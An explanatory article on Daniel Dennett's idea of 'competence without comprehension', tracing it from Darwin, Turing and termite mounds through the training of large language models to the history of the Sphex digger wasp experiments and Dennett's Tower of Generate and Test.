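# Competence without comprehension, from evolved organisms to large language models

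## What does "competence without comprehension" mean?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do a job well without understanding it. Competence here means the ability to behave appropriately and reliably over some range of conditions. Comprehension, or understanding, means grasping why the behaviour is right. It comes in degrees, which show in how well something can adapt the behaviour, explain it and correct it. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies more reliably than most people but doesn't know what a number is. Dennett thought that nature was full of such cases, and that understanding came late and developed out of them. The phrase has attracted new interest since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write essays and computer code, because people disagree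 sharply about whether these programs understand what they write.

### Darwin's critic and Turing's clerks

Dennett usually introduced the idea through a critic of Charles Darwin, Robert Mackenzie Beverley. Beverley was an English controversialist who, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley*, wrote against the church, Cambridge University and, anonymously, Darwin's theory. His book *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* came out in 1867, though Dennett dated it to 1868 and gave the author's name as Robert Beverley MacKenzie. Beverley complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". If Darwin was right, the maker of a perfect machine need not know how to make it, and Beverley called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". He meant the summary to sound absurd, but Dennett thought it was exactly right.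 Dennett (2013) said "Bingo. He's got it" after showing the passage to an Oxford audience in his talk *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*.

Natural selection needs no understanding because each step is mindless. Organisms vary, offspring inherit much of the variation, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Over many generations, small improvements accumulate in hearts and eyes, although nothing in the process understands what a heart is for. In his 2009 colloquium paper *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett called this the "bubble-up" theory of creation. He contrasted it with the older "trickle-down" theory, in which everything comes from something grander than itself, and ultimately from an all-knowing God.

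Dennett saw the same move in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the groundwork for the digital computer. Before Turing, thousands of clerks, many of them women, worked as "computers", calculating tables for navigation, gunnery and engineering. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett recounted how Turing took these clerks as his model and broke their work into smaller and smaller steps until no step called for judgement. A clerk may struggle to tell 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance, so the procedure has her check a few digits at a time. Turing limited how many symbols she could take in at one moment, and he let her next action depend only on those symbols and her current "state of mind". A machine can hold such a state in the position of its parts, so it can do the clerk's work.

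A child can add one to a binary number without knowing that the marks are numbers. She starts at the rightmost digit. If it is a 1, she writes 0 in its place, moves one square to the left and applies the same rules again. If it is a 0 or a blank, she writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100, or eleven into twelve. She would get the right answer every time even if she thought the marks were an embroidery pattern. Dennett adapted Beverley's sentence to say that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

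Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, called Darwin's and Turing's inversions "sibling species". They differ in that Turing knew what arithmetic was, and rules for addition work because somebody who understood addition wrote them, whereas nobody wrote the plan of a heart. In the Atlantic essay, Dennett raised the objection that the programmer's genius might bring back the trickle-down theory, with Turing in the role of God. He answered that a machine able to imitate any other machine could also revise its own instructions and far surpass its designer, and he pointed out that Turing had defended the idea of a learning machine in 1950. This answer concedes that a hand-written program shows only that the performer can do without understanding. Showing that the designer can do without it too requires Darwin's case, or a machine whose rules no programmer wrote.

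### The assumption that gets inverted

Both inversions go against the common and rarely stated belief that skill follows from understanding. Parents send children to school and frown on rote learning because they hold this belief. Dennett suggested "Comprehend in order to be competent" as the motto of modern education. He granted that this is nearly always good advice for human beings, but denied that it describes how skill arises in general.

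1. People assume that skilled performance flows from understanding, either in the performer or in whoever designed the performer.
2. Turing's machines do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, so a performer can lack understanding.
3. Natural selection produced hearts, eyes and instincts, and it has no mind, so the source of a design can lack understanding too.
4. Human beings, who do understand some things, are themselves products of natural selection.
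5. In the history of life, then, understanding is a late effect of competence and was never its original source.

One clear case is enough to establish each of the claims about Turing's machines and natural selection. The dispute is over step 4, which concerns the human mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that species descend from common ancestors but denied that natural selection explains their features. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris accepts natural selection but thinks it could not have produced the human mind without the intelligence of a Christian God. Someone who agrees with either of them can accept that calculators don't understand what they are doing and still reject the conclusion.

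The argument shows that skill can exist without understanding, but whether a particular animal understands what it is doing is a separate question. Dennett complained about both the "romantics" who read too much into clever animals and the "killjoys" who read too little, though his own starting point was closer to the killjoys'. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, called comprehension "almost always optional" in nature. He recommended that researchers treat the lack of human-level comprehension, even in chimpanzees, as their null hypothesis, which evidence could then overturn.

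### Termites, Gaudí and reasons that nobody had

Dennett's favourite illustration puts a photograph of an Australian termite mound beside one of the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look remarkably alike. Gaudí had manifestos and blueprints, and his orders passed down through layers of subordinates to the workers who set the stone. The termite queen gives no orders, and no termite has a plan of the mound. Each termite responds to its immediate surroundings according to inherited dispositions. On the classic account, a worker that finds freshly worked soil is more likely to drop its own load there, so a small heap gathers more soil and grows into a pillar.

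Yet the mound makes sense as a piece of engineering. Its channels help the nest exchange stale air for fresh, and this explains why they are there, much as it would explain a chimney. An architect has such a reason in mind before the chimney is built, but no termite ever did. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, meaning one that explains why a trait exists although no organism or designer ever represented it. The explanation holds because colonies whose inherited habits happened to produce better-ventilated mounds left more descendants, which inherited those habits.

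The colloquium paper also compares a lobster trap with the sieve that the larva of the caddis fly, an insect that grows up in water, builds to strain food from the current. The sieve has its features for much the same reasons as the trap, but while the trap's reasons can be read in a patent application, the sieve's are not written down anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process that shaped it. Similarly, a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food, but it has no "Need to Know" why, as Dennett put it. He took the expression from the intelligence services, which keep secrets from their own staff for security. In nature the lack of understanding saves resources, according to notes at steve.blog (2009) on one of his talks, because a brain uses resources to represent reasons and the chick gets its meals without doing so.

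In a passage that appears on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett describes natural selection as an "automatic reason finder", but warns that "discovers" and "endorses" belong in scare quotes because selection has no mind. We can still speak of a reason that nobody had, because the explanation is testable. If the channels had not helped the colony, selection would not have kept them. A more serious objection is that a clever biologist can invent a purpose for anything. Dennett replied that engineers' measurements provide an independent check, since researchers have measured the acuity of eagles' eyes and the discriminating powers of echolocating bats without assuming that evolution made them good. This check works well for sense organs but less well for a behaviour with no agreed standard of measurement, where a free-floating rationale remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

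Gaudí's brain, which designed the church, resembles the termite colony more than an architect's office. No neuron directs the others, or as Dennett told Tufts Now (2020), there is "no boss neuron". In an interview excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he put the number at 86 billion neurons, "each more clueless than a termite", and asked how anyone could organise them into Gaudí's mind. His answer involves several kinds of learning and a good deal of culture.

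### People who work without the reason

Humans also show competence without comprehension. In the Oxford talk, Dennett borrowed an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back and not the ones that sink, and this selection makes the design more seaworthy over generations. Good theories about hulls may speed this up a little, but the design improves even if all the builders' theories are wrong.

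At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, young women, many of them just out of high school, turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. The machines were separating uranium for an atomic bomb, but the women's supervisors did not tell them so. People higher up understood the work and kept its purpose secret for security. The Breton case is a stronger example of competence without comprehension, since perhaps nobody knew why the best hulls were best.

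Neither group was clueless in the way a termite is. An Oak Ridge operator knew that she had a job, that there was a war on and that somebody was hiding something from her. Dennett made this distinction when the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck explored his comparison of human societies to organisms. He said that people may be dupes about the larger scheme they serve, but they "can wonder what it's all about", which neither a termite nor a neuron can do. The human examples therefore show that a person can fail to comprehend one particular thing while comprehending much else. Speech may be the most common example. Children use words before they fully know what the words mean, and Dennett thought one of the most valuable features of language was that it can carry information down a chain of speakers who do not really understand what they are repeating.

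### Three ways to predict the same object

Because it is so easy to over-attribute understanding, we need a way to talk about clever things without deciding in advance whether they understand. Dennett offered three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. A chess program on a laptop illustrates all three.

From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behavior using the laws of physics and what it is made of. If the battery runs flat, the screen will go dark, whatever the position on the board. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes the thing will do what people built it to do, or what evolution or training shaped it to do. A click on "new game" will put the pieces back on their starting squares. That prediction can fail if the program has a bug, because it ignores the details of how the program works. From the intentional stance, one treats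 the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, so if a bishop attacks its queen and it has no better move, it will rescue the queen.

One could in principle predict the queen's move from the physical stance too, but nobody could trace the state of billions of transistors in time. A person using the intentional stance can predict the move in a second without ever having seen the code. The intentional stance also works on termites. If someone breaks a hole in a mound, we can treat the colony as though it wanted its wall back and predict that workers will seal the hole.

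A person can use the intentional stance on a chess program without believing that the program understands chess. The stance measures competence, meaning how well a thing behaves as an understanding agent would. Dennett went further and held that if the stance reliably predicts a thing's behaviour across a wide enough range, the thing really does have beliefs, because having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. His critics think he left out the difference between having a belief and acting as if one had it.

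### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers write a training program to adjust these values rather than setting them by hand. Training usually has several stages.

During pretraining, the model receives stretches of text from an enormous corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. For each parameter, the program works out which small change would have reduced the penalty, and makes that change. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Text is often hard to continue well without something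 that functions as knowledge; for example, the most likely token after "17 times 23 equals" depends on the product.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, often conversations with good replies that people wrote or chose, which makes the model more likely to answer. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained to imitate human raters' preferences, or an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it passes its tests.

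Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a model works on a hard sum, for example, these steps become part of the input from which it predicts the answer. If training rewards correct final answers, it strengthens habits that tend to produce them, such as checking a result, whether or not anyone specifically asked for those habits.

This puts language models somewhere between Turing's clerks and Darwin's organisms. Engineers understand the training program, as Turing understood his tables, but they did not write the rules that the finished model follows and can read only a small part of them from its parameters. Training resembles natural selection in that a mechanical cycle, repeated many times, keeps what works, so the model may have features that exist for reasons nobody wrote down. The resemblance is loose, because each training step calculates how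 to change the parameters to improve a score that engineers chose. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and nobody chose what counts as fitness.

Unlike termites, language models also have a body of writing to learn from. Nearly everything a model learns from in pretraining came from people, most of whom understood at least some of what they were writing. When a chatbot gives a sound explanation of why bridges need expansion joints, someone probably understood the reasons in it at some point, as with the reasons for the lobster trap. That history doesn't settle whether anything in the model understands them, just as it doesn't for a speaker in the middle of Dennett's chain.

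### The modest claim and the strong one

The phrase is used for two claims. The modest one is that competence can exist without comprehension. The adding rules and the cuckoo chick are enough to establish it, and a person can accept it while holding almost any view of the human mind.

The strong claim is that comprehension is made of competences, so that enough of them, properly organised, are all that understanding requires. Dennett argued for this partly by analogy: living cells consist of unliving parts, and the other abilities of living things come from parts that comprehend nothing, so why should comprehension be "the lone exception"? He also argued that understanding comes in degrees. In the Atlantic essay, he proposed that a processor "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when instructed to. An operating system sorta understands that it is correcting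 errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Each level is a somewhat smarter building block for the level above. He found no principled line between sorta understanding and the real thing, even in people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett said that he sorta understood E=mc².

The analogy gives a good reason not to rule out comprehension in a whole merely because its parts lack it, but it does not establish which arrangements of parts comprehend. Some of Dennett's opponents can accept the analogy. The philosopher John Searle, whom Dennett named among the chief resisters, agreed that single neurons understand nothing, but denied that running a program is enough for understanding, whatever the program does. The argument from gradations has a similar gap, since a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either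 side.

The strong claim also limits where the slogan applies. If understanding consists of competences, then a thing with a great many of them must have some understanding, and "without" is strictly true only of things with few, simple competences. Dennett recognized this, writing that as a machine's competence grows, the insistence that it embodies no comprehension at all sounds "less and less persuasive".

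On the modest claim, a language model's fluent answer doesn't prove that it understands, because fluency is a competence. But on the strong claim, we can't dismiss the model just because it only predicts tokens, since Gaudí's thinking was also done by neurons that only fire. Someone who accepts both claims still has to say which competences count, and how flexibly a system must combine them before it understands rather than "sorta" understands.

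## How rigid is the digger wasp, the standard example of mindless routine?

Since the 1960s, philosophers have often used a wasp to illustrate competence without comprehension. The female *Sphex*, a solitary digger wasp, makes a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, stores it underground and lays an egg on it, so that the larva has fresh food when it hatches. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone, apparently to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and goes down to check again. In the famous version, the experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

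The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such behaviour "sphexish", meaning that it looks intelligent but repeats blindly when somebody changes the conditions. Universities still teach the wasp as a clear example of rigid instinct, as in NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps. But biologists who repeated the experiment got mixed results.

### How the story lost its exceptions

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre (1823–1915) devised the test and published it in 1879. He believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, and he used his observations of insects to argue against evolution. He took the result to show that an instinct works perfectly under natural conditions but cannot cope with any others.

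Fabre reported more variation among the wasps than later retellings do. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and he gave up before she did. Other wasps in the colony were just as stubborn, and so was the next year's generation at the same site. Then he tried a colony some distance away. Those wasps went through the routine two or three times, then seized the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. The next day, in a different place, he found stubborn wasps again. Fabre concluded that some tribes were clever but most were dull, though he had sampled only a handful of colonies.

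The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced how the clever tribe disappeared from retellings of the experiment. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described it in their 1931 popular survey of biology, *The Science of Life*, and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels. In the same paragraph they added that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had repeated the test and that their wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed *The Science of Life* among the references for his 1963 book *The Machinery of the Brain*. His version kept the forty repetitions but left out the Peckhams and didn't mention Fabre, which made the story hard for readers to check.

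Wooldridge wanted to explain brains as machines. The wasp's repetition reminded him of subroutines that a computer runs on certain inputs, and he hoped to explain human intelligence in a similar way. Dennett quoted the passage in 1973 as a case where a mechanical explanation is enough, without any appeal to beliefs and desires. Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and presented the wasp as the opposite of what people feel themselves to be. In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, Dennett used it to describe a fear that we might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

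Fabre thought the wasp showed how far instinct is from a mind, whereas Dennett thought that if mechanism explains an insect's apparent intelligence, it should also explain ours, since we are more complicated but not different in kind. Keijzer suggests the story lasted partly because people on both sides could use it, so nobody had much motive to check it. In 2003 a philosopher wrote that "all Sphex wasps can be caught out" by moving the cricket. The Encyclopedia of Life tells the story about the great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, but Fabre's forty trials were on a different species. The Peckhams did test *ichneumoneus*, and their wasp broke out of the routine.

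### What happened when biologists moved the prey

Keijzer also collected the later experiments, some of them on *Ammophila*, a related genus that hunts caterpillars. A "repeat" in the table is one more trip into the burrow after the experimenter has moved the prey.

| Experimenter | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | Forty repeats by one wasp without a break in the routine; two or three repeats in one colony |
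| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, one wasp | About four, four and seven repeats on different days, then straight in |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then straight in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | Fifteen repeats, then she grabbed the prey too fast for him to move it |
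| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 wasps made all fifteen repeats, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish |

Jane Brockmann ran the most careful version, as part of a five-year study. She placed the prey 2, 4, 6 or 8 centimetres from the entrance in one of four directions, which gave sixteen positions, including the spot where the wasp herself had left it. She tested each wasp on the fifteen unfamiliar positions in random order and then on the familiar one, from which the wasp always drew the prey in.

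These numbers are evidence against the legend of the rigid wasp, but they don't show that wasps are reliably flexible either. Of the 22 wasps that either broke out of the loop or kept going to the end, 12 kept going, and since Brockmann stopped at fifteen repetitions, nobody knows how much longer they would have continued. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. The Peckhams' wasp escaped on each day of testing, but she began each day with the old routine and took longest to abandon it on the last day, so her earlier escapes didn't help her later.

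There may also be good reasons for the repeated visit. Brockmann found that prey easily jams in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and she thought the re-entry was almost certainly an adaptation to this. Another wasp may have slipped inside. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, females will fight other wasps they meet in the burrow while bringing in prey, so an unchecked nest is risky for a wasp with a load. Walter Teschner noticed that some *Ammophila sabulosa* females enter head first and turn round inside, so that they come out facing the prey. To omit the visit, such a wasp has to learn to turn at the entrance instead.

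A visit takes only a few seconds, and hardly anything moves a cricket forty times in a row outside an experiment, so "Check the burrow whenever you have put the prey down" is a sensible rule, even though an experimenter can make it look foolish. Dennett could accept all this without giving up his point. Checking for jams and intruders would be a free-floating rationale for the visit, as ventilation is for the channels in a termite mound. Brockmann's explanation shows that the habit is useful, but it doesn't show whether the wasp understands why.

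Teschner also watched a natural version of the test. On sandy slopes, caterpillars often slide away while the wasp is getting into position. One female, wasp number 91, brought her caterpillar up to a steep entrance six times and lost hold of it each time. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance, held it back with her legs while she turned, and then drew it in. This is a single observation, but it is hard to explain as a fixed routine.

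### The wasps that keep a schedule

Moving the prey tests only a small part of a digger wasp's behavior. Research on how mothers feed their young has done the most to change biologists' view of these insects. Most species stock a nest once and leave, but a few bring more food as the larva grows. Rosenheim et al. (2025) note that researchers have documented this in only a handful of *Ammophila* species, so the findings below may not hold for *Sphex*.

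A mother heath sand-wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, puts a paralysed caterpillar in a burrow, lays an egg on it and seals the entrance. Two or three days later she opens the burrow and goes in without any food. If the egg hasn't hatched, she delays the next delivery. If a parasite has got in, she abandons the nest. If the larva is healthy, she starts to bring more caterpillars.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested how much depends on that inspection. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at the start and end of each stage of nesting, in 277 trials. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused a caterpillar, but just after it, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took one. Wasps that were starting to dig a burrow always refused, but 30 of 33 accepted once the burrow was ready. A rule such as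 "take any caterpillar you find" can't produce this pattern.

The pattern doesn't prove that the wasp uses what she finds inside, though. The visit could simply trigger the next stage of a fixed sequence, whatever the burrow contained, and she would still refuse before it and accept after it. The team didn't alter the contents of the burrows. They examined the brains of 34 wasps and found that inspecting females differed most from the others, with more activity in genes linked to learning and memory, but only four of the wasps were inspecting.

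In an experiment dating from 1941, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced natural burrows of *Ammophila adriaansei* with plaster nests, which let them count the caterpillars inside and change the number. Mothers adjusted their later deliveries to the size of the larva and the amount of food left, and a single inspection affected their behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next. A mother following a fixed sequence would have brought the same amount regardless of what was in the nest.

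This is also the species that repeated its routine up to twenty times when Baerends moved its prey. It was flexible about how much food to bring but rigid about how to get it into the nest. Baerends explained this by a hierarchy of internal states, each of which allows some actions and blocks others. Drawing in a caterpillar is near the bottom of the hierarchy, where the wasp has few alternative movements, so it takes a long time to find one. Whether or not his theory is right, his results are a reason to ask how rigid a particular behaviour is before asking how rigid an animal is.

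Heath sand-wasps also look after several nests at once, each at a different stage. In a 2025 study of 189 wild females, the biologists Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster found an average of 4.8 nests per mother and a maximum of nine. A mother hides each entrance when she leaves, and her nests may lie among hundreds of other females' nests, according to BBC News' *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory*. Even so, only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest, according to the British radio station LBC.

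The mothers generally fed their young in order of age, which lowers the risk that one starves, and they changed the order if one died. The researchers swapped some mothers' caterpillars for larger ones as the wasps prepared their burrows. These mothers waited longer before bringing more food to the offspring in that burrow, and used the delay to start new offspring. The wasps did make mistakes, especially when they had more offspring or when a death had altered the order, according to the University of Exeter, where Field works.

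In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the team credit the wasps with using information about what happened, where and when. The evidence for "where" is very strong, since a mother has to find a hidden entrance among many others. The evidence for "what" is weaker, because a mother inspects the burrow before she brings more food. She may have delayed because she saw a half-eaten caterpillar rather than because she remembered its original size. She would still have to remember what she saw and act on it later, as Baerends's wasps did.

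These mothers are flexible, but they can fail to detect that a larva isn't their own. Field, Savill and Foster (2023) found in *Brood parasites that care* that females sometimes replace the egg in another female's nest with their own. The owner may replace that egg in turn, and the two can go back and forth up to eight times. Intruders usually help to feed the larva in the nest, and often the owner feeds it too. When both do, one of them must be feeding a larva that isn't hers. The owner seems to feed whichever larva is in her nest, which in most cases is her own.

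### A test in three steps

These experiments differ in what the experimenter changed, and that is what makes some of them more informative than others. A general test has three steps:

1. Identify the niche, meaning the range of conditions under which the competence was selected or trained, and work out what goal the behaviour serves there.
2. Change one feature and leave the rest alone. Choose either a feature that should matter to the goal or one that should not.
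3. See whether the behaviour follows the goal or a cue that usually goes along with it. Behaviour that follows the goal changes when a relevant feature changes and still succeeds when an irrelevant one does. Behaviour that follows a cue carries on when it should change, or fails over something trivial.

The Baerendses' plaster-nest experiment is a good test of flexibility because it changed something that matters to a larva, the amount of food, and the mother adjusted her deliveries to suit. Moving the cricket is a weaker test because the change may not be as irrelevant as it seems. If a burrow can jam or admit an intruder while the wasp isn't watching, checking it again serves her goal. To find out whether the repeated check is a fixed routine or a useful precaution, researchers would need to vary the danger, for example by putting intruders in some burrows, and see whether those wasps check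 more often than wasps whose burrows have always been safe. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model by altering a familiar problem.

Poison frogs provide a clearer case of behaviour that follows a cue. *Allobates femoralis*, a small frog, carries its tadpoles to water on its back, presumably to get its own young to a pool. The experiment in *Induced parental care in a poison frog* kept the cue, tadpoles on the back, but used tadpoles that were not the frog's own. The frogs still went through the whole sequence of heading for a pool, inspecting it, leaving the tadpoles there and returning home. Touch is the suspected trigger, but the researchers have not established this.

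Yet the journey depends on long-term memory of where the pools are. The frog travels skilfully but doesn't seem to check whether it should make the trip. Calling the whole performance "rigid" or "flexible" would miss half of this, so each feature has to be tested separately. An animal that adjusts to one change may not adjust to the next.

### Does the idea survive the bad anecdote?

Keijzer objects that thinkers built the idea of sphexishness on one wasp and ignored the others, and he is right about the history. The story is worthless as evidence that insects in general are rigid, but Dennett sometimes used it that way. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), for example, he cited it in passing to support the remark that insects' behavioural routines are "relatively rigid". Readers of *The Science of Life* already had grounds to doubt the story in 1931.

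The concept requires only that some behaviour looks intelligent in its niche and goes wrong, or continues pointlessly, outside it. The frogs meet this condition, and perhaps so do the twelve wasps that never left Brockmann's loop. Dennett's view that sphexishness comes in degrees also fits the full record better than it fits the legend, in which the wasp is simply a machine. In the experiments, the number of repeats ranges from two to forty and varies between species, between colonies of the same species, and from day to day in the same wasp. One can then compare behaviours by how many kinds of change they keep working under, how long the animal takes to escape from a loop, and whether the escape lasts.

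People have loops of this kind too. Someone who has just moved house may drive home from work and find herself outside her old front door. She followed a cue, the usual turning, that used to lead her home. The main difference from the wasp is that she notices the mistake, can say what went wrong and will probably get it right within a week. The Peckhams' wasp also got it right eventually, but had to do so again the next day.

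Keijzer also sees rigid behavior in the scholars who kept retelling the story. Two philosophers writing in 2007 acknowledged in a footnote that somebody had questioned the wasp's rigidity, but they used the example anyway because the general idea was clear enough. Keijzer suspects that the story is especially appealing because it shows an apparent agent falling under someone else's complete control. He points to an experiment in which people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they could start the display themselves. Nobody has tested this explanation on the wasp story, but the footnote alone shows that scholars can keep citing an example after a relevant fact has changed.

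The flexible wasps count more against Wooldridge's reading than against Dennett's main claim. Wooldridge took repetition as a sign of mechanism, which suggests that flexible behaviour must come from something else. But a computer program can keep a schedule for nine nests as easily as it can get stuck in a loop, so flexibility is no evidence against mechanism. Flexibility is relevant to comprehension, though, because comprehension shows partly in flexible use. On Dennett's own graded view, a mother who adjusts her deliveries to the food already in the nest "sorta" understands that her larva needs food, even if she has no idea why she checks the burrow.

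## By what steps does Dennett think learning turned into understanding?

A mother wasp that "sorta" understands that her larva needs food understands much less than a person who can explain why. Dennett tried to describe the steps in between by ranking creatures according to how they try out new behaviour. He called the ranking the Tower of Generate and Test, because on every floor one process produces candidates and another weeds out the bad ones. In the simplest creatures the candidates are whole organisms and the test is whether they survive and breed, while humans can also produce sentences and test them by argument.

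In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), Dennett admitted that the scheme was "outrageously oversimplified". *Kinds of Minds* (1996) added that the floors almost certainly don't match distinct periods of evolution, since different lineages took the steps in overlapping ways. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith traces the idea behind the tower to a 1975 paper in which Dennett argued that whenever something becomes better adapted, trial and error must ultimately explain it.

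### Four ways to learn that a berry is poisonous

| Creature | What produces the candidates | What tests them | What a failure costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Mutation and the shuffling of genes | Survival and reproduction | A life, or the chance to have offspring | A cuckoo chick that pushes eggs out of the nest |
| Skinnerian | The animal's own varied actions | Reward and punishment | Pain or wasted effort, and sometimes a life | A pigeon that learns tricks for food |
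| Popperian | Actions that the animal considers | Its information about the world | A little time | A rat that explores an empty maze and later uses what it learned to find food there |
| Gregorian | Other people's ideas and tools, as well as its own | Other people's experience and criticism | Often nothing to the learner, because somebody else has already paid | A person who obeys a warning label |

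Dennett names his four kinds of creature, in order, after Darwin, Skinner, Popper and Gregory. B. F. Skinner was the behaviourist psychologist who trained pigeons with rewards. The philosopher Karl Popper said that testing ideas in the head allows "our hypotheses to die in our stead". The psychologist Richard Gregory argued that tools, including words, make their users more intelligent.

Suppose that a new red berry starts to grow where a hundred animals feed. A few berries cause vomiting, and a full meal kills.

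If the animals are merely Darwinian, none of them can learn anything about the berry. Some inherit a taste for red food, and others a dislike of it. Those that like red food die, so the others leave more young, and after enough generations the whole population avoids it. This takes many lives, and if the plant's berries turn yellow, the process has to start again.

A Skinnerian animal can change its behaviour during its own life. It eats a few berries, vomits, and becomes less likely to eat them again. This works only because it inherited a nervous system in which vomiting acts as a punishment. As Dennett pointed out, an animal born with its rewards and punishments reversed would be doomed, so natural selection still plays a part. Each animal has to learn for itself, so the group may go through up to a hundred bouts of sickness, and any animal that eats a full meal on its first visit learns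 nothing.

A Popperian animal can reject the berry before tasting it. Perhaps it has seen a dead bird with red juice on its beak, so when it reaches the bush, it works out what would happen if it ate, and goes elsewhere. This takes a lot of information about the world, because testing actions in the head is no better than chance unless it usually favours the ones that would succeed. The information need not form a miniature copy of the world, though. Dennett observed that pilots can prepare for emergencies by reading a book that explains what might go wrong, as well as by using a flight simulator.

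In a Gregorian group, somebody says "Don't eat the red ones", and one person's sickness can spare the other ninety-nine and their grandchildren, even if nobody remembers who was sick. Chimpanzees show how much it can matter whether a group has the right idea. Some wild groups fish for termites with sticks, while others, according to Dennett, have termites nearby and leave them alone.

A test that carries less risk can also be less reliable. In one experiment that Dennett described, rats ate a new food and were then injected with a drug that made them sick. Afterwards they avoided the food, although it was harmless. Babies who have just learned to crawl refuse to cross a pane of strong glass over a drop, even if they have never fallen. In both cases the animal is safe but mistaken, and it may never find out, because it doesn't try the thing it fears. A false rumour can likewise keep a village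 from eating a good food for centuries.

### Where understanding comes in

To explain how a creature comes to grasp why its behaviour is right, Dennett starts from two ways of designing a control system. In one, each part has only the information it needs for its own job, like the cuckoo chick that pushes out eggs without knowing why. Dennett compared the other to a commando team in a war film, whose members each know as much as possible about the whole mission and can improvise when something goes wrong.

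As with the wasps, an experimenter can tell the two designs apart by changing the conditions. Dennett's favourite example was an experiment on beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. A person who understood what dams are for would have left the loudspeakers alone.

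Dennett thought that language did the most to move human beings towards the commando design, because it lets us examine our own thoughts. An animal that makes a mistake has to get on with its life, and it often can't tell which of its actions was to blame. Someone who can put the mistake into words can go back over it later, in any order and at any speed, and ask other people where she went wrong. Dennett saw science as the most deliberate form of this, in which people make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. Chimpanzees may be good judges of one another, but they can't compare notes, and he thought this was one reason they understand so little.

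Not everybody agrees that so much depends on words. The psychologist Merlin Donald pointed to Brother John, a monk whose epileptic seizures sometimes left him without language for minutes or hours. He couldn't speak or understand words, even in his own head, yet he could still follow what was going on around him and work a tape recorder. Dennett replied that Brother John had learned such skills with the help of language. He compared wordless human thought to barefoot waterskiing, which people can do only briefly and only after they have learned on skis. This is a fair reason not to rely much on Brother John's case, but it isn't evidence that such thought requires learning language first. Dennett admitted that he didn't know how far an animal can get without words. He wondered, for example, whether a chimpanzee could picture a man climbing a rope with a dustbin over his head.

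### Learning that one thing predicts another

Godfrey-Smith accepts that some ways of learning had to come before others, but he thinks Dennett left one out near the bottom. Animals that learn this way can learn that one event predicts another. He calls them Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that ideas that occur together come to prompt each other. Psychologists call this kind of learning classical conditioning. In the best-known case, Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before their food arrived and came to respond to the bell as they did to food.

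Dennett had grouped Hume, Pavlov and Skinner together as theorists of one simple kind of learning, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the difference between them matters. If pressing a lever delivers food, a Humean animal could learn that food follows a press and run to the tray whenever the lever happened to go down. But it would have no reason to press the lever. To press it because that worked last time, an animal has to register the results of its own actions, as a Skinnerian creature does.

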